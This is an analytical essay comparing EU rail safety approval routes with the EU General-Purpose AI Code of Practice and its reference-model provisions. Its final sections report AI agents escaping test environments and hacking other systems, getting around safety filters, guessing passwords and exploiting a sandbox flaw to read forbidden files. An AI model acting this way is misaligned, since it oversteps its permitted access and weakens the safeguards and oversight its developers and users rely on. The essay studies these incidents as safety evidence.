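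EN 18286 is a quality management standard. It covers how an organisation that provides AI systems, in any sector, should define, run and maintain its internal procedures. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* identifies the standard's main audience as providers of high-risk AI systems, the Act's category for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. A developer of general-purpose models could adopt it voluntarily and might make fewer mistakes. But the standard names no hazards, so the developer could not cite it in a hazard record against an entry such as "helps a user to attack a hospital network".

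The wider standards programme looks similar. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists risk management systems, the governance and quality of datasets, and logging among the subjects on which it requested standards. A logging standard could prescribe a concrete feature, but logs mostly help people find out afterwards what went wrong. An annex to each harmonised standard links its clauses to provisions of the law, and the presumption of conformity covers only those provisions. A company could therefore be presumed to have a lawful logging system even if nobody has judged the risk from its model.

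These standards do well on recognition because national standards bodies vote on them, but outsiders have had trouble following the drafting. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about how the standards bodies do this work. The rail condition on availability concerns only the finished text, so drafting that is hard to follow doesn't disqualify a standard, but an assessor will find it harder to learn why the drafters thought a particular measure was enough.

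### Management and functional safety standards

The main international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, has the same limitation. It requires an organisation to assess the risks of its AI systems and choose controls for them. An annex lists controls to consider, and the organisation may leave some out if it explains why. A certificate therefore shows that the organisation has a process for deciding how to handle risks, but two certified developers could make opposite decisions about the same hazard.

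Functional safety standards are much stricter. The best known, IEC 61508, covers electronic and programmable equipment that performs safety functions, and engineers in many industries have used it or its descendants for decades. It doesn't name the hazards either. The engineer analyses the equipment's hazards, gives each safety function a safety integrity level, which sets how rigorously it must be developed, and then applies the techniques for that level. Rail law uses such standards similarly under explicit risk estimation, where a proposer uses them to control failures built into the design after the analysis has established how serious those failures would be.

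Many of the techniques also assume that engineers can trace each requirement to the part of the software that fulfils it. A frontier model has billions of weights, and nobody wrote any of them to fulfil a particular requirement. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 publication on functional safety and AI, discusses this kind of problem, but it is a technical report, so it sets no requirements that a developer could comply with.

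These standards are more useful for the equipment around a model. If a model controls a robot arm, established rules for guards and emergency stops can keep people from being crushed, whatever the model does. Electrical standards can likewise control hazards from the installations in the developer's data centre. Developers can therefore use codes of practice for hazards that ordinary engineering can control without relying on the model's behaviour, but these are rarely the hazards that worry people about frontier AI.

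### Developers' own frameworks

A developer's safety framework at least deals with frontier models directly. Signatories of the EU AI Code must adopt one that defines tiers of systemic risk and outlines the safeguards they would need at each tier. They must reassess it at least every twelve months while their models are on the market, and sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate.

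A code doesn't strictly need wide recognition, because rail law lets an assessor accept one that the sector doesn't recognise. Availability isn't much of an obstacle either, because signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of confirming it. The weak points are control of the hazard and evidence of compliance. A developer could put almost anything under the heading "Strong safeguards against misuse", and an assessor can't check whether a developer has correctly applied a rule that doesn't specify what the safeguards must be.

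Some individual rules could do better. For example, a framework might forbid publishing the weights of any model above a certain tier. An assessor could reasonably accept that rule for one specific hazard, the developer's own irreversible release of a dangerous model, because the rule works regardless of what happens inside the model. But it would do nothing about misuse through the developer's chat service, and it depends on the developer putting the model in the right tier.

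### The legal effect of the EU AI Code

The EU AI Code is the most serious candidate because it has official backing and directly addresses frontier models. Independent experts drafted it with many interested parties, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed it as an adequate voluntary way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. The Code is well recognised, though not by the whole industry. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and the list doesn't include Meta or the large Chinese developers.

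The AI code has a weaker legal effect than a rail code. Objective A of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, makes the code a guide to demonstrating compliance, but states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Signing brings less paperwork and more legal certainty than other ways of showing compliance, but the Commission can still find that a signatory has broken the law. Rail law protects a proposer much better, because once the proposer has completed the process, the national safety authority may not request additional checks or analyses unless it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk.

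The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models from before August 2025 into compliance (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories of the Code, about safety incidents. This shows that signing the Code does not end the Commission's scrutiny, though it does not show that either company broke the Code.

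The disclaimer in Objective A does not rule out treating the Code as a rail-style code. It concerns a company's legal duties, and a measure can control a hazard without giving its user legal immunity. What a developer does when it follows the Code matters more than the disclaimer.

### Whether the EU AI Code is a method or a code

Measure 4.1 of the EU AI Code requires developers to describe and justify how they will decide whether systemic risks are acceptable. For each risk, they must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, such as how much it could help a novice make a pathogen. At least one tier must be above what the model has reached. Developers must also justify how their use of the tiers ensures that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. They must include a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model's capabilities and users can bypass safeguards.

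Under Measure 4.2, the developer may proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment.

This is very close to the procedure in Annex I. The table compares both with the principles that SafeCap checks.

| | Rail method | EU AI Code | Interlocking principles |
|---|---|---|---|
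| Who identifies the hazards | The proposer | The developer, who must include four specified risks | The authors of the standard |
| Who chooses the controls | The proposer | Mostly the developer | The authors of the standard |
| Who decides what is acceptable | For estimated risks, the proposer applies criteria based on EU law or national rules | The developer applies criteria it has written and justified | The authors decided when they fixed the rule |
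| What a reviewer examines | The process and its results | The developer's justification and evidence | Whether the program obeys each rule |
| What happens if the risk is too high | The proposer adds measures and reassesses | The developer adds measures and reassesses | The designer corrects the program or justifies a deviation |

The EU AI Code matches the rail method and differs from the interlocking principles in almost every row. It gives the developer more freedom than the rail method does, because the developer can write its own acceptance criterion and a railway that estimates a risk can't.

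Measure 5.1 of the Code lists controls, including filtering a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse requests and limiting access to vetted users, but only as examples. The requirement is for safeguards that are "appropriate", which includes being robust enough against deliberate attempts to defeat them. Judging whether a filter is robust enough requires some idea of how many people will attack it and what they could do if they succeeded. By contrast, SafeCap can check whether a program obeys an interlocking principle without any information about how often trains derail.

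Using the whole EU AI Code as a rail code of practice would therefore be circular. A rail code is meant to let a proposer accept a risk without analysing it, but a developer can't comply with the EU AI Code until it has analysed the risk and found it acceptable. The EU AI Code requires developers to estimate every systemic risk, with only limited relief for models similar to a safe reference model.

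Little evidence supports the controls, either. Signatories recognise in the Code's recitals that finding the most effective methods of making these models safe "remains an evolving challenge". They usually have to meet the state of the art, which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. A rail code generally records what the sector has already found to work, so it would be unlikely to include a measure at the forefront of research.

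The best example of a more specific part of the Code is Measure 8.1, on who is responsible for managing systemic risk within the company. The Code presumes that a developer has fulfilled this measure if it follows a set arrangement, as appropriate for its risks. This presumption resembles the wording of point 2.3.5. Under the arrangement, for instance, the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the Commission's digital department, relates the arrangement to best practice in other safety-critical industries and adds a detailed checklist. Good management makes it more likely that someone will deal with a hazard, but it doesn't control any particular hazard.

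### Measures against the theft of model weights

The best counterexample is the part of the Code that protects a model's weights from theft. Appendix 4 pairs each objective with at least one specific measure. Developers have to, among other things:

- require more than one form of identification from people who log in to the network;
- keep a secure register of every device and location that stores the weights;
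- encrypt the weights in transport and storage, as appropriate, with at least 256-bit security;
- review at least every six months which people and programs may have access to the weights;
- carry out background checks on staff who could read or alter unreleased weights;
- run models inside sandboxes, isolated environments that make it harder for a model to copy itself out.

This looks a lot like a rail code. It names a hazard and prescribes controls, most of which an assessor could check by inspection. It also handles deviations almost the same way as point 2.3.6. A developer that departs from a listed measure must achieve the same objective by other means and justify the alternative in its report to the AI Office.

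There is also better evidence for these measures than for anything else in the Code, because many of them are ordinary cybersecurity practices. Banks and governments have long encrypted files and restricted access to them, and much of that experience should apply to files of model weights. The Code also requires developers to report how far their measures align with outside guidance, such as international standards or a RAND report on securing model weights.

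But a developer must do more than implement the whole list. Samwald and colleagues require it to set a security goal, specifying the attackers it intends to withstand, and to take appropriate measures to meet that goal, including those in Appendix 4. The goal has to cover insiders and outside groups without state backing. The glossary describes such an outside group as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and existing attack infrastructure, but no access to the company. If the developer also expects a hostile government to attack, the listed measures may be inadequate. In rail, by contrast, the risk counts as acceptable when the proposer follows the code.

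There is also less experience with preventing a model from stealing its own weights. The prescribed measure is a sandbox, but Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases of AI agents escaping test environments and hacking other systems. Escaping a test environment is different from copying the weights, and a better sandbox might have contained the agents. Still, an assessor who knew about these cases could hardly treat sandboxing as a measure with a record of success.

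Even so, part of the appendix could pass the rail conditions. An assessor could reasonably accept the measures on encryption, access and identification for a narrowly defined hazard, such as an outside criminal group copying the weights from storage. The developer would need additional measures against spies, insiders and the model itself, and point 2.3.7 allows this kind of combination. The developer would also have to show that its hazard record covers misuse through the chat service, which doesn't require stealing the weights.

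### Codes that began as company practice

A defender of the AI documents could reply that this comparison is unfair to a young industry, because rail codes also began as company practice. British railways used block working and interlocking before Parliament made them compulsory, and the interlocking standard that Iliasov and colleagues cite is still a Network Rail company standard. If one company's rules can count as a code of practice in rail, a developer's rules shouldn't be rejected just because a developer wrote them.

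The reply is right about authorship, since rail law doesn't restrict who may write a code and lets an assessor accept one that isn't widely recognised. But Network Rail runs most of Britain's main-line infrastructure, and several competing suppliers have designed interlockings to its principles. A bad rule would cause problems in many places and for many engineers, some of whom would have good reason to complain. A framework that one developer applies to its own models, and can rewrite within a year, is tested much less in this way.

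AI rules could still follow the same path if several developers applied the same measure to successive models and learned from each other's failures. The EU AI Code already includes some of what this would require. It defines best practice as what developers accept as the best available methods, and its signatories have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. Developers must also report serious incidents, normally within five days for the theft of model weights, and follow up with an analysis of the causes.

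However, these reports go to the authorities, who must protect confidential information in them. The AI Office might learn that the same kind of filter had failed at three companies while a fourth, unaware of the failures, was still installing it. Railways learned from the Armagh accident because everyone could find out what had happened. Unless the AI Office finds a way to share the lessons without revealing confidential information, developers will struggle to build the shared record that a code of practice needs.

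## Acceptance by comparison with a reference system in rail

Where no code of practice fits, the comparison route lets the proposer rely on experience with a similar system that a railway has run for years without trouble. Under point 2.4.1 of Annex I, that system can serve as the reference system if it appropriately covers one, several or all of the hazards. The older level crossing, for example, covered the hazard of barriers coming down too late.

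### Which systems qualify

Point 2.4.2 sets four conditions:

- Service has shown the reference system to be acceptably safe, so it would still get approval today in the country concerned.
- Its functions and interfaces are similar to those of the new system.
- It runs under similar operational conditions.
- It runs under similar environmental conditions.

The wording implies that approval follows from a good record, but a system with a good record may still not qualify for approval. An old carriage whose doors passengers can open while the train is moving at full speed may have run for decades with few accidents, yet an authority would be unlikely to approve a new carriage with such doors. The approval test stops proposers from copying outdated designs indefinitely.

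Operational conditions include maintenance. In *Practical examples on CSM-RA*, a set of training slides from the French railway SNCF, Castellani (2017) gives the example of a detector for overheated axle bearings. How often bearings overheat depends on how well the operator maintains its trains, so one operator's statistics may not hold for another operator or even for other trains.

The regulation doesn't define "similar". The proposer has to argue for the similarity and the assessment body has to judge the argument.

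### What the comparison saves

If all four conditions hold, the risks from the hazards that the reference system covers count as acceptable under point 2.4.3. The proposer may take the safety requirements from the reference system's safety analyses or records, and can shorten the search for hazards, as with a code of practice.

The proposer can still use the comparison when the new system deviates from the reference system. Suppose the new crossing has LED warning lights and the old one has bulbs. Under point 2.4.4, the proposer must show that the new crossing is at least as safe. It could point to another crossing that already uses LEDs, follow a standard for signal lamps, or estimate the risk that a road user fails to see the light. If it can't show that the new crossing is as safe, point 2.4.5 requires it to identify additional measures for the deviation through a code of practice or explicit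 estimation.

### How much service proves how much

The European Commission did not say how many hours of operation make a system "proven in use", but statistics can at least show how strong a safety claim a clean record supports.

Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e<sup>−λT</sup>. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

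e<sup>−λT</sup> = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

The true rate may be far lower than the bound, which only rules out rates so high that the record would be surprisingly lucky. For instance, twenty years without a failure at one crossing only rule out rates above roughly one failure every seven years.

A fleet collects hours much faster. If 1,000 trains each run for 5,000 hours a year, they accumulate 5 million hours annually.

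| Failure-free service | Hours | 95% upper bound on failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One crossing for 20 years | 175,000 | About 17 in a million |
| 1,000 trains for 1 year | 5 million | 6 in 10 million |
| 1,000 trains for 30 years | 150 million | 2 in 100 million |
| 1,000 trains for 600 years | 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

The strictest harmonised design target is one failure in a billion hours, and it applies to functions whose failure could kill many people. No railway can show that it meets this target from service experience alone. A single failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/T and lengthen the 600 years to about 950.

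Technical standards require much less service. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) reports that the functional safety standard IEC 61508 requires 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure for the lowest safety integrity level. By the formula above, this supports a rate of one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, the upper limit for that level. For the two highest levels, the 2003 edition of the rail standard EN 50129 recommended a million hours of operation and at least two years of experience, together with a safety analysis and records of even minor changes. A million hours supports a rate of 3 failures per million hours, which is at least thirty times the upper limit for either level. Most of the confidence must therefore come from how engineers designed and checked the equipment. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao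 et al., 2020) develops statistical methods for combining that kind of evidence with a service record.

To use the comparison route, a proposer must show that the reference system has an acceptable safety level, but doesn't have to prove any particular accident rate. A system will usually pass if an authority approved it and it has since run without serious accidents. For the rarest and worst accidents, however, that record adds little evidence of safety beyond the original approval.

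### When old hours stop counting

The 3/T bound depends on several assumptions, chiefly that conditions stay the same. Schäbe and Braband explain why this matters even for software, which doesn't wear out. A software fault is in the program from the start and causes a failure only when some unusual input triggers it. If the inputs keep arriving in the same random pattern, failures will seem to occur at a constant rate. That rate depends on the environment as well as the software, so it can change suddenly when the environment does.

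The European rocket Ariane 5 is the classic example of a reused component failing under new conditions. Its navigation unit came from Ariane 4, whose programmers had left one variable unprotected because they thought it could never grow too large. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, so the variable overflowed, and the rocket was lost on its first flight in June 1996. Even without this difference, the Ariane 4 flights were weak evidence that the unit was reliable. If it worked perfectly on all 116 missions, as Schäbe and Braband assume, and each lasted about an hour, that would be only about 116 hours of operation.

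Operating conditions can also change while the equipment stays in the same place. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave several patients massive overdoses. One of its faults appeared only if the operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. Typing that fast took practice, so the danger probably grew as staff became more skilled. Schäbe and Braband estimate that the machines ran for about 50,000 hours without trouble before the first accident, which gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 6 per 100,000 hours. By January 1987, on the same rough figures, there had been six accidents in about 100,000 hours, a rate consistent with the earlier trouble-free record.

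Proposers also have to be able to observe every failure, and they have to record each one along with the hours each unit was actually in use. If engineers fix a bug, Schäbe and Braband usually regard the result as a different component, so the count starts again.

Discarding all operating hours from before a change seems wasteful. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) tried to calculate how much evidence those hours still provide. In their example, a self-driving car has driven through winter without a failure and now faces summer in the same city. Difficult situations make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Under the example's assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provide as much evidence as about 120 failure-free summer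 ones.

Additional winter driving adds less and less confidence. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be 84.4% confident that the car fails less than once in 1,000 scenarios. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios raises this to about 90%, after which it levels off. The remaining doubt is partly about whether the two seasons are comparable, which more winter driving can't resolve. The exact gain depends on the assessor's starting beliefs, but the limit matters for railways because a long record in different conditions can't make up for a weak argument that the conditions are similar.

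### The train driver as a reference system

A driverless train on an open line has to detect people, cars and fallen trees on the track. Tagiew (2023) points out in *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* that no standards yet exist for this task, so the risk cannot be accepted by applying a code of practice. Explicit risk estimation requires data on timetables, braking, route geometry, the frequency of obstacles and the consequences of hitting them. A comparison with the human driver requires only data on how well drivers detect obstacles.

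Tagiew and Balaji (2025) argue in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* that rail law allows a person to be a reference system. Both work at the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research, part of the Federal Railway Authority, but did not write on the authority's behalf. Their argument relies on the word "similar" in point 2.4.2. Because the regulation doesn't require the machine to reproduce a driver's whole mind, the proposer can divide the driver's work into functions, such as detecting an object and deciding whether it is an obstacle, and compare the machine with the driver on each one.

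The machine's outputs are clearly similar to a driver's, since it brakes and sounds the horn. For the inputs, Tagiew and Balaji report a consensus that a colour camera is similar to the human eye. If the machine uses other sensors and the assessor finds them too different, point 2.4.4 applies and the proposer has to show at least the same level of safety through another reference system or another route. They conclude that, in either case, someone has to measure how well drivers perform.

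The definitions in the regulation support this reading. A "system" is any part of the railway that is subject to a change, and only the narrower term "technical system" excludes human operators. The claim about cameras is weaker. Tagiew and Balaji cite a German specification as evidence of the consensus, but it was still unpublished when they wrote. Although a camera and an eye both take in light, a neural network processes the image very differently from a brain, and this affects which obstacles each misses.

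A comparison limited to obstacles would also leave out some of what drivers do. Drivers may notice and brake for other hazards, and Tagiew's examples include buckled rails, damaged overhead wires, faulty level crossing gates and loads slipping on passing trains. Drivers also feel collisions, while research on automatic collision detection for main lines is at a very early stage. If the new train lacks one of these abilities, it deviates from the reference system, and the proposer has to deal with the resulting hazard separately.

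### How well drivers see

Tagiew and Balaji collected earlier measurements of how far away drivers notice things on the track. The table gives median distances from German field experiments.

| Object | By day | At night |
|---|---|---|
| Person in a safety jacket | 400 m | Under 60 m |
| Passenger car | 300 m | Under 60 m |
| Person without a safety jacket | 240 m | Under 60 m |
| Rectangle of 2 m², 30% contrast | Over 750 m | 180 m |
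| Rectangle of 2 m², 8% contrast | 500 m | Under 60 m |

Tagiew calculates that a train travelling at 130 km/h needs about 652 metres to stop, assuming a steady deceleration of 1 m/s². At that speed, most drivers therefore can't avoid hitting a person on the track, even in daylight. Braking still reduces the impact speed and gives people more time to escape. If the driver sees a stranded car from 350 metres, about as far as the horn carries, and brakes, the train hits it at roughly 88 km/h, and the people inside have more than 11 seconds to get out.

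The German research project ATO-Sense added measurements from two train simulators. It recorded 711 reactions by 43 qualified drivers, who sounded the horn when they saw an orange or brown cube beside or on the track. The researchers varied four conditions:

- speed (40, 100 or 160 km/h);
- the size of the cube (90 or 180 cm);
- its contrast with the background;
- the train protection system (driving by sight, the older German PZB system, or the European ETCS).

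The cubes appeared about 800 metres ahead on straight track. For each reaction, the data include the time taken, the distance to the cube and the time left before reaching it.

These data are useful for setting a target for reaction times, but neither the project report nor the cleaned dataset gives the number of cubes that drivers missed altogether, and a missed obstacle is the main hazard. Tagiew and Balaji suggest deriving the number from the raw data or running more experiments. Even if drivers had missed no cubes, the rule used above would only show that they miss fewer than about 1 in 240, and only if repeated reactions by the same driver are treated as independent.

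The drivers were probably also more alert than usual. They knew that cubes would appear, met up to eight of them in about half an hour, and didn't have to decide whether to brake. In ordinary service, a driver may go for months without seeing anything on the line. The results therefore probably overstate human performance, and a machine that matched them would detect cubes on straight track at least as well as drivers normally do.

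### How many collisions drivers avoid

Accident records describe real conditions, but they leave out the obstacles that trains didn't hit. Lahneche, Haag and colleagues (2024) therefore assumed, in *Analysing Railway Accidents*, that drivers can never stop in time at night or in a curve. Under this assumption, every obstacle there leads to an accident, so the accident rate shows how common obstacles are. If obstacles are equally common on straight track by day, a lower accident rate there must be due to the driver.

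They used 611 accidents from one European region between January 2022 and January 2024. Trains did 41.55% of their running in good visibility, meaning on straight track by day, but only 33.72% of the accidents happened there. The share of collisions that drivers avoid in good visibility is therefore:

1 − (33.72 / 41.55) ÷ (66.28 / 58.45) ≈ 28%

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 40%. Over all conditions, the estimate is only about 12%.

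The interval covers sampling error but not errors in the assumptions. Lahneche and colleagues counted bends with a radius of up to 10 km as curves, and drivers can often see far around such gentle bends. If they sometimes stop in time there, the true figure is higher than 28%. Wild animals were among the most common obstacles, and if they cross the line more often at night, the true figure is lower. Four of the six researchers also worked for Futurail, a company that develops driverless trains and would benefit from a low benchmark. The result is good evidence that drivers fail to prevent most collisions with obstacles, but 28% is too uncertain to use as a pass mark.

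### Equal averages, different failures

Lahneche and colleagues conclude that a driverless train should detect obstacles at least as well as a human, and that expectations should stay reasonable because humans can't avoid every collision. This is sensible up to a point, since demanding perfection would keep drivers in the cab even when a machine would kill fewer people.

But when two detectors have the same average detection distance, which one does better can depend on the train's speed. Tagiew reports that machines' detection distances vary much less than humans'. Suppose human drivers and a machine both detect people at a median distance of 240 metres. At 72 km/h the train needs 200 metres to stop, and the machine will stop it in time more often because it has fewer very late detections. At 88 km/h the train needs 300 metres, and the drivers will do better because some of them spot the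 person unusually early.

Machines also miss different things than drivers do. A driver is most likely to miss a person who is far away, in the dark or half hidden. A neural network is also more likely to miss people in these conditions, but it can fail to detect someone standing in plain sight too. Its failures are also systematic, meaning that they are built into the design and recur under the same conditions. If one driver overlooks a person crouching by the rail, the next driver may not, whereas every train with the same software probably would.

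Human assessors may find such failures hard to weigh. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) asked people to rate a simulated detector that sometimes missed people near the tracks. Their ratings depended partly on how easy the missed person was to see, but most strongly on the person's position relative to the tracks, although the participants knew that the detector couldn't take this into account. An assessor who only watches footage may therefore judge the machine on something other than its task, so it is better to set the criteria beforehand.

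The better approach is to compare driver and machine in each important situation, such as a child by day, an adult at night or a person lying down. Where the machine does worse, the proposer can treat the situation as a deviation and add a measure such as a lower speed or a fence. The French "at least as good" rule would let large gains at night offset small losses by day. The European version would allow this only if the proposer records "collision with a person" as one hazard rather than several, but a single entry could hide that the machine endangers some group of people more than a driver would.

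Railways are beginning to collect the necessary evidence. In September 2026, *Siemens toont haalbaarheid van volledig autonome trein* (Claij, 2026) reported that a Siemens train had left its depot and driven itself to its departure station in a project with Deutsche Bahn. The partners also worked on technical requirements that could form the basis for standards and approval. Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the German programme for digital railways, describes a test of Bosch's obstacle detector on a second train in the Stuttgart suburban network. The detector runs in shadow mode, watching the track without controlling the train. It can therefore be compared directly with the driver on the same obstacles, much as Deutsche Bahn compared people and machine side by side in its train inspection trials.

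However, one train won't meet enough obstacles. A detector would have to detect about 300 in a row to support the claim that it misses fewer than 1% of them. In the region that Lahneche and colleagues studied, the equivalent of about 140 trains in constant service had 921 recorded accidents in two years, or roughly three per train per year. At that rate, one train would need about ninety years to meet 300 obstacles, and the whole fleet would need about eight months. To support a separate claim about children at dusk, the detector would have to detect another 300 obstacles of that kind, which even the fleet would take far longer to meet.

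## Comparing a new AI model with an earlier one

When a developer assesses a new AI model, the model it released before is usually an obvious candidate for the reference system. The two often share a design, most of their safeguards and many customers. Appendix 2 of the EU AI Code lets developers rely on this kind of comparison, and this provision is the Code's closest counterpart to the rail principle of comparison with a reference system.

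### What Appendix 2 requires

The European Commission's text calls the earlier model a "safe reference model". A model can have this status for one systemic risk and not for another. It qualifies if:

- it was on the market before the Code's publication, or its developer has completed the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent the report to the AI Office;
- the developer making the comparison knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards;
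- there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The Code assumes that developers know enough about their own models to use them as the reference. To use someone else's model this way, they need all the information that a full assessment would require, including the weights, so a rival's closed model can't serve as the reference.

The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a risk if:

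- the developer has looked for risks and foresees no materially different way for this one to arise;
- the new model scores no higher than the reference on any relevant light-weight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error;
- the developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies, affordances (such as access to tools) or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think it has increased.

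Developers may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk, but they must leave a safety margin for measurement errors and gaps in what they know about the reference.

The developer of a similarly safe model doesn't have to bring in independent external evaluators before release, give outside evaluators free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its report. It can also skip the six-monthly update of that report if the model is similarly safe for every systemic risk the developer has identified.

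Under Appendix 2, comparing a new model with an earlier one reduces outside scrutiny, but the developer still has to do most of the analysis. It must test the model, estimate its risks, decide whether they are acceptable and justify the comparison to the AI Office. This differs greatly from rail, where a valid comparison is enough to make the risk acceptable. The rail method saves the proposer some analysis but still requires an independent assessor.

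If the reference loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or do everything it had skipped. The new model can stay on the market in the meantime, unless the developer finds that the model's risks are no longer acceptable. The rail regulation (European Union, 2013) has no such grace period. It requires a company that learns of a problem with a safety measure to tell the others affected, including any operators it knows of that use the same measure in other systems.

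### The two sets of conditions side by side

| Rail condition | Nearest condition in Appendix 2 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Service has proved the reference system acceptably safe | The model was on the market before the Code's publication, or its developer has assessed it fully and found its risks acceptable | The Code sets no minimum period of service |
| The reference system would still get approval today | No other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable | Nobody has to show that an old model would pass a new assessment |
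| Similar functions and interfaces | No materially different risk scenario, no higher benchmark scores, no known difference that materially increases the risk | The Code is more specific, but counts only differences that make the risk worse |
| Similar operational conditions | Affordances and risk scenarios cover part of this | The Code has no separate condition on who uses the model and for what |
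| Similar environmental conditions | Only the general clause on "other reasonable grounds" | Attackers' skills and society's defences may have changed |
| No equivalent | Enough knowledge of the reference model | The Code is stricter |

The missing condition on use matters when a developer widens access. Suppose a developer first offers a model to 200 vetted laboratories and a year later releases an equally capable one to the public. Benchmarks would show no difference, but the second model would be available to many more people who want to misuse it. A careful developer would notice this when writing its risk scenarios, but rail law would require it to check, because similar operational conditions are a separate requirement.

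### References that nobody has fully assessed

Under the Code's date rule, some powerful models could become safe reference models without a completed assessment under the Code, provided there are no reasonable grounds for concern. They include OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The experts who led the drafting named these three as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market at the time, in a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

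The drafters had a practical reason to allow this, because no model had completed the assessment the Code describes when it came out. Without the date rule, there would have been nothing to compare a new model with. The rule also matters less every month, because a model no more capable than the leading models of mid-2025 is well behind the frontier by late 2026.

The absence of reported concerns about an earlier model is a weak substitute for evidence that it was safe. A developer that has barely tested the model has no grounds for concern to report, while one that has tested it thoroughly may well have found some. Rail law instead requires the proposer to show that the reference system has an acceptable safety level.

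Under the EU AI Code, a model released after July 2025 needs a full assessment to serve as a reference, but no service record. It can become a reference on the day it goes on sale, once the AI Office has its report. A reference system in rail has performed well over years of use, whereas a model's status as a reference under the Code usually means that its developer has completed the required documentation and believes the result.

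### What six months of service can show

If a developer's earlier model has been in use for six months without a catastrophe, that does little to fill this gap. Under the 3/T bound from the rail comparison, with T equal to half a year, the record rules out only rates above about six catastrophes a year. For a model released in July 2025 and still in use in December 2026, the bound would be about two a year. Showing a rate below one per century would take 300 years without a catastrophe.

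Heavy use of the model doesn't lower the yearly rate of catastrophes that its record can support. Suppose the model handled a billion conversations in those six months. The record then supports a rate below 3 catastrophes per billion conversations, which at two billion conversations a year is again a rate below six a year. Railways gain from a large fleet because their strictest targets apply per operating hour of a single function. For a catastrophe that would affect a whole country, people care how often it happens each year.

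Harm may also occur long after the model's use that contributed to it. Someone who got useful help with a pathogen might need two years to use it to cause harm, and by then the model's record would already have been counted as free of harm. The bound also assumes constant conditions, but users keep finding new ways to get past a model's safeguards and connecting it to new tools.

The earlier model could still be very safe, and its short clean record is consistent with that. Six months of heavy use could provide excellent evidence about frequent, visible problems, such as the rate at which a model gives bad medical advice. But it provides almost no evidence about rare and severe harms, which most of the EU AI Code is about.

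### The agent incidents of 2026

The safety record also has some flaws. Besides the OpenAI and Anthropic agents that escaped test environments and hacked other systems, Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with each model to report its tests, describe smaller incidents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports that the model occasionally tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions during internal use. After an accidental logout, an unfinished version tried to get back into a service by guessing common passwords. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports that an outside tester saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox to read files it wasn't supposed to reach.

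There are good reasons not to give these cases too much weight. Anthropic rated the file-reading incident as low in severity. It found that the behaviour seen in internal use occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and that the models were trying to finish a user's task, not pursuing goals of their own. Tests often deliberately put a model in unusual conditions, so an escape during a hacking test differs from one in ordinary service.

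Railways, however, also count failures that hurt nobody. If a train passes a red signal and stops before the next one, the event goes into the statistics because the same failure could kill people another time. By that standard, the agent incidents belong in the service record because they are failures of the controls meant to keep a model within its limits. A rate of 0.01% would still allow up to 100 of them in every million completions.

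Anthropic seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. In July it rated the risk from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developer didn't intend) as very low. In the September card it rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low, citing greater uncertainty after the disclosures about cybersecurity tests. The revision is modest and reasonable, but a developer can no longer point to a lack of incidents to argue that its earlier model is proven in use. It has to argue that what went wrong was minor and that its controls would stop anything worse, and that requires an estimate of the risk.

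Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's assessment of all its models, notes that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests. The disclosure led to a worse rating for the risk of known chemical and biological weapons. A service record is evidence only about the system that was actually running, and for those eleven months Anthropic was running a different system from the one it thought it had.

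Appendix 2 treats each risk separately, so the incidents don't disqualify a model as a reference for every risk. If an agent guesses passwords, that is a reason to doubt the model as a reference for loss of control or cyberattacks, but it has little bearing on biological weapons.

### Judging similarity by light benchmarks
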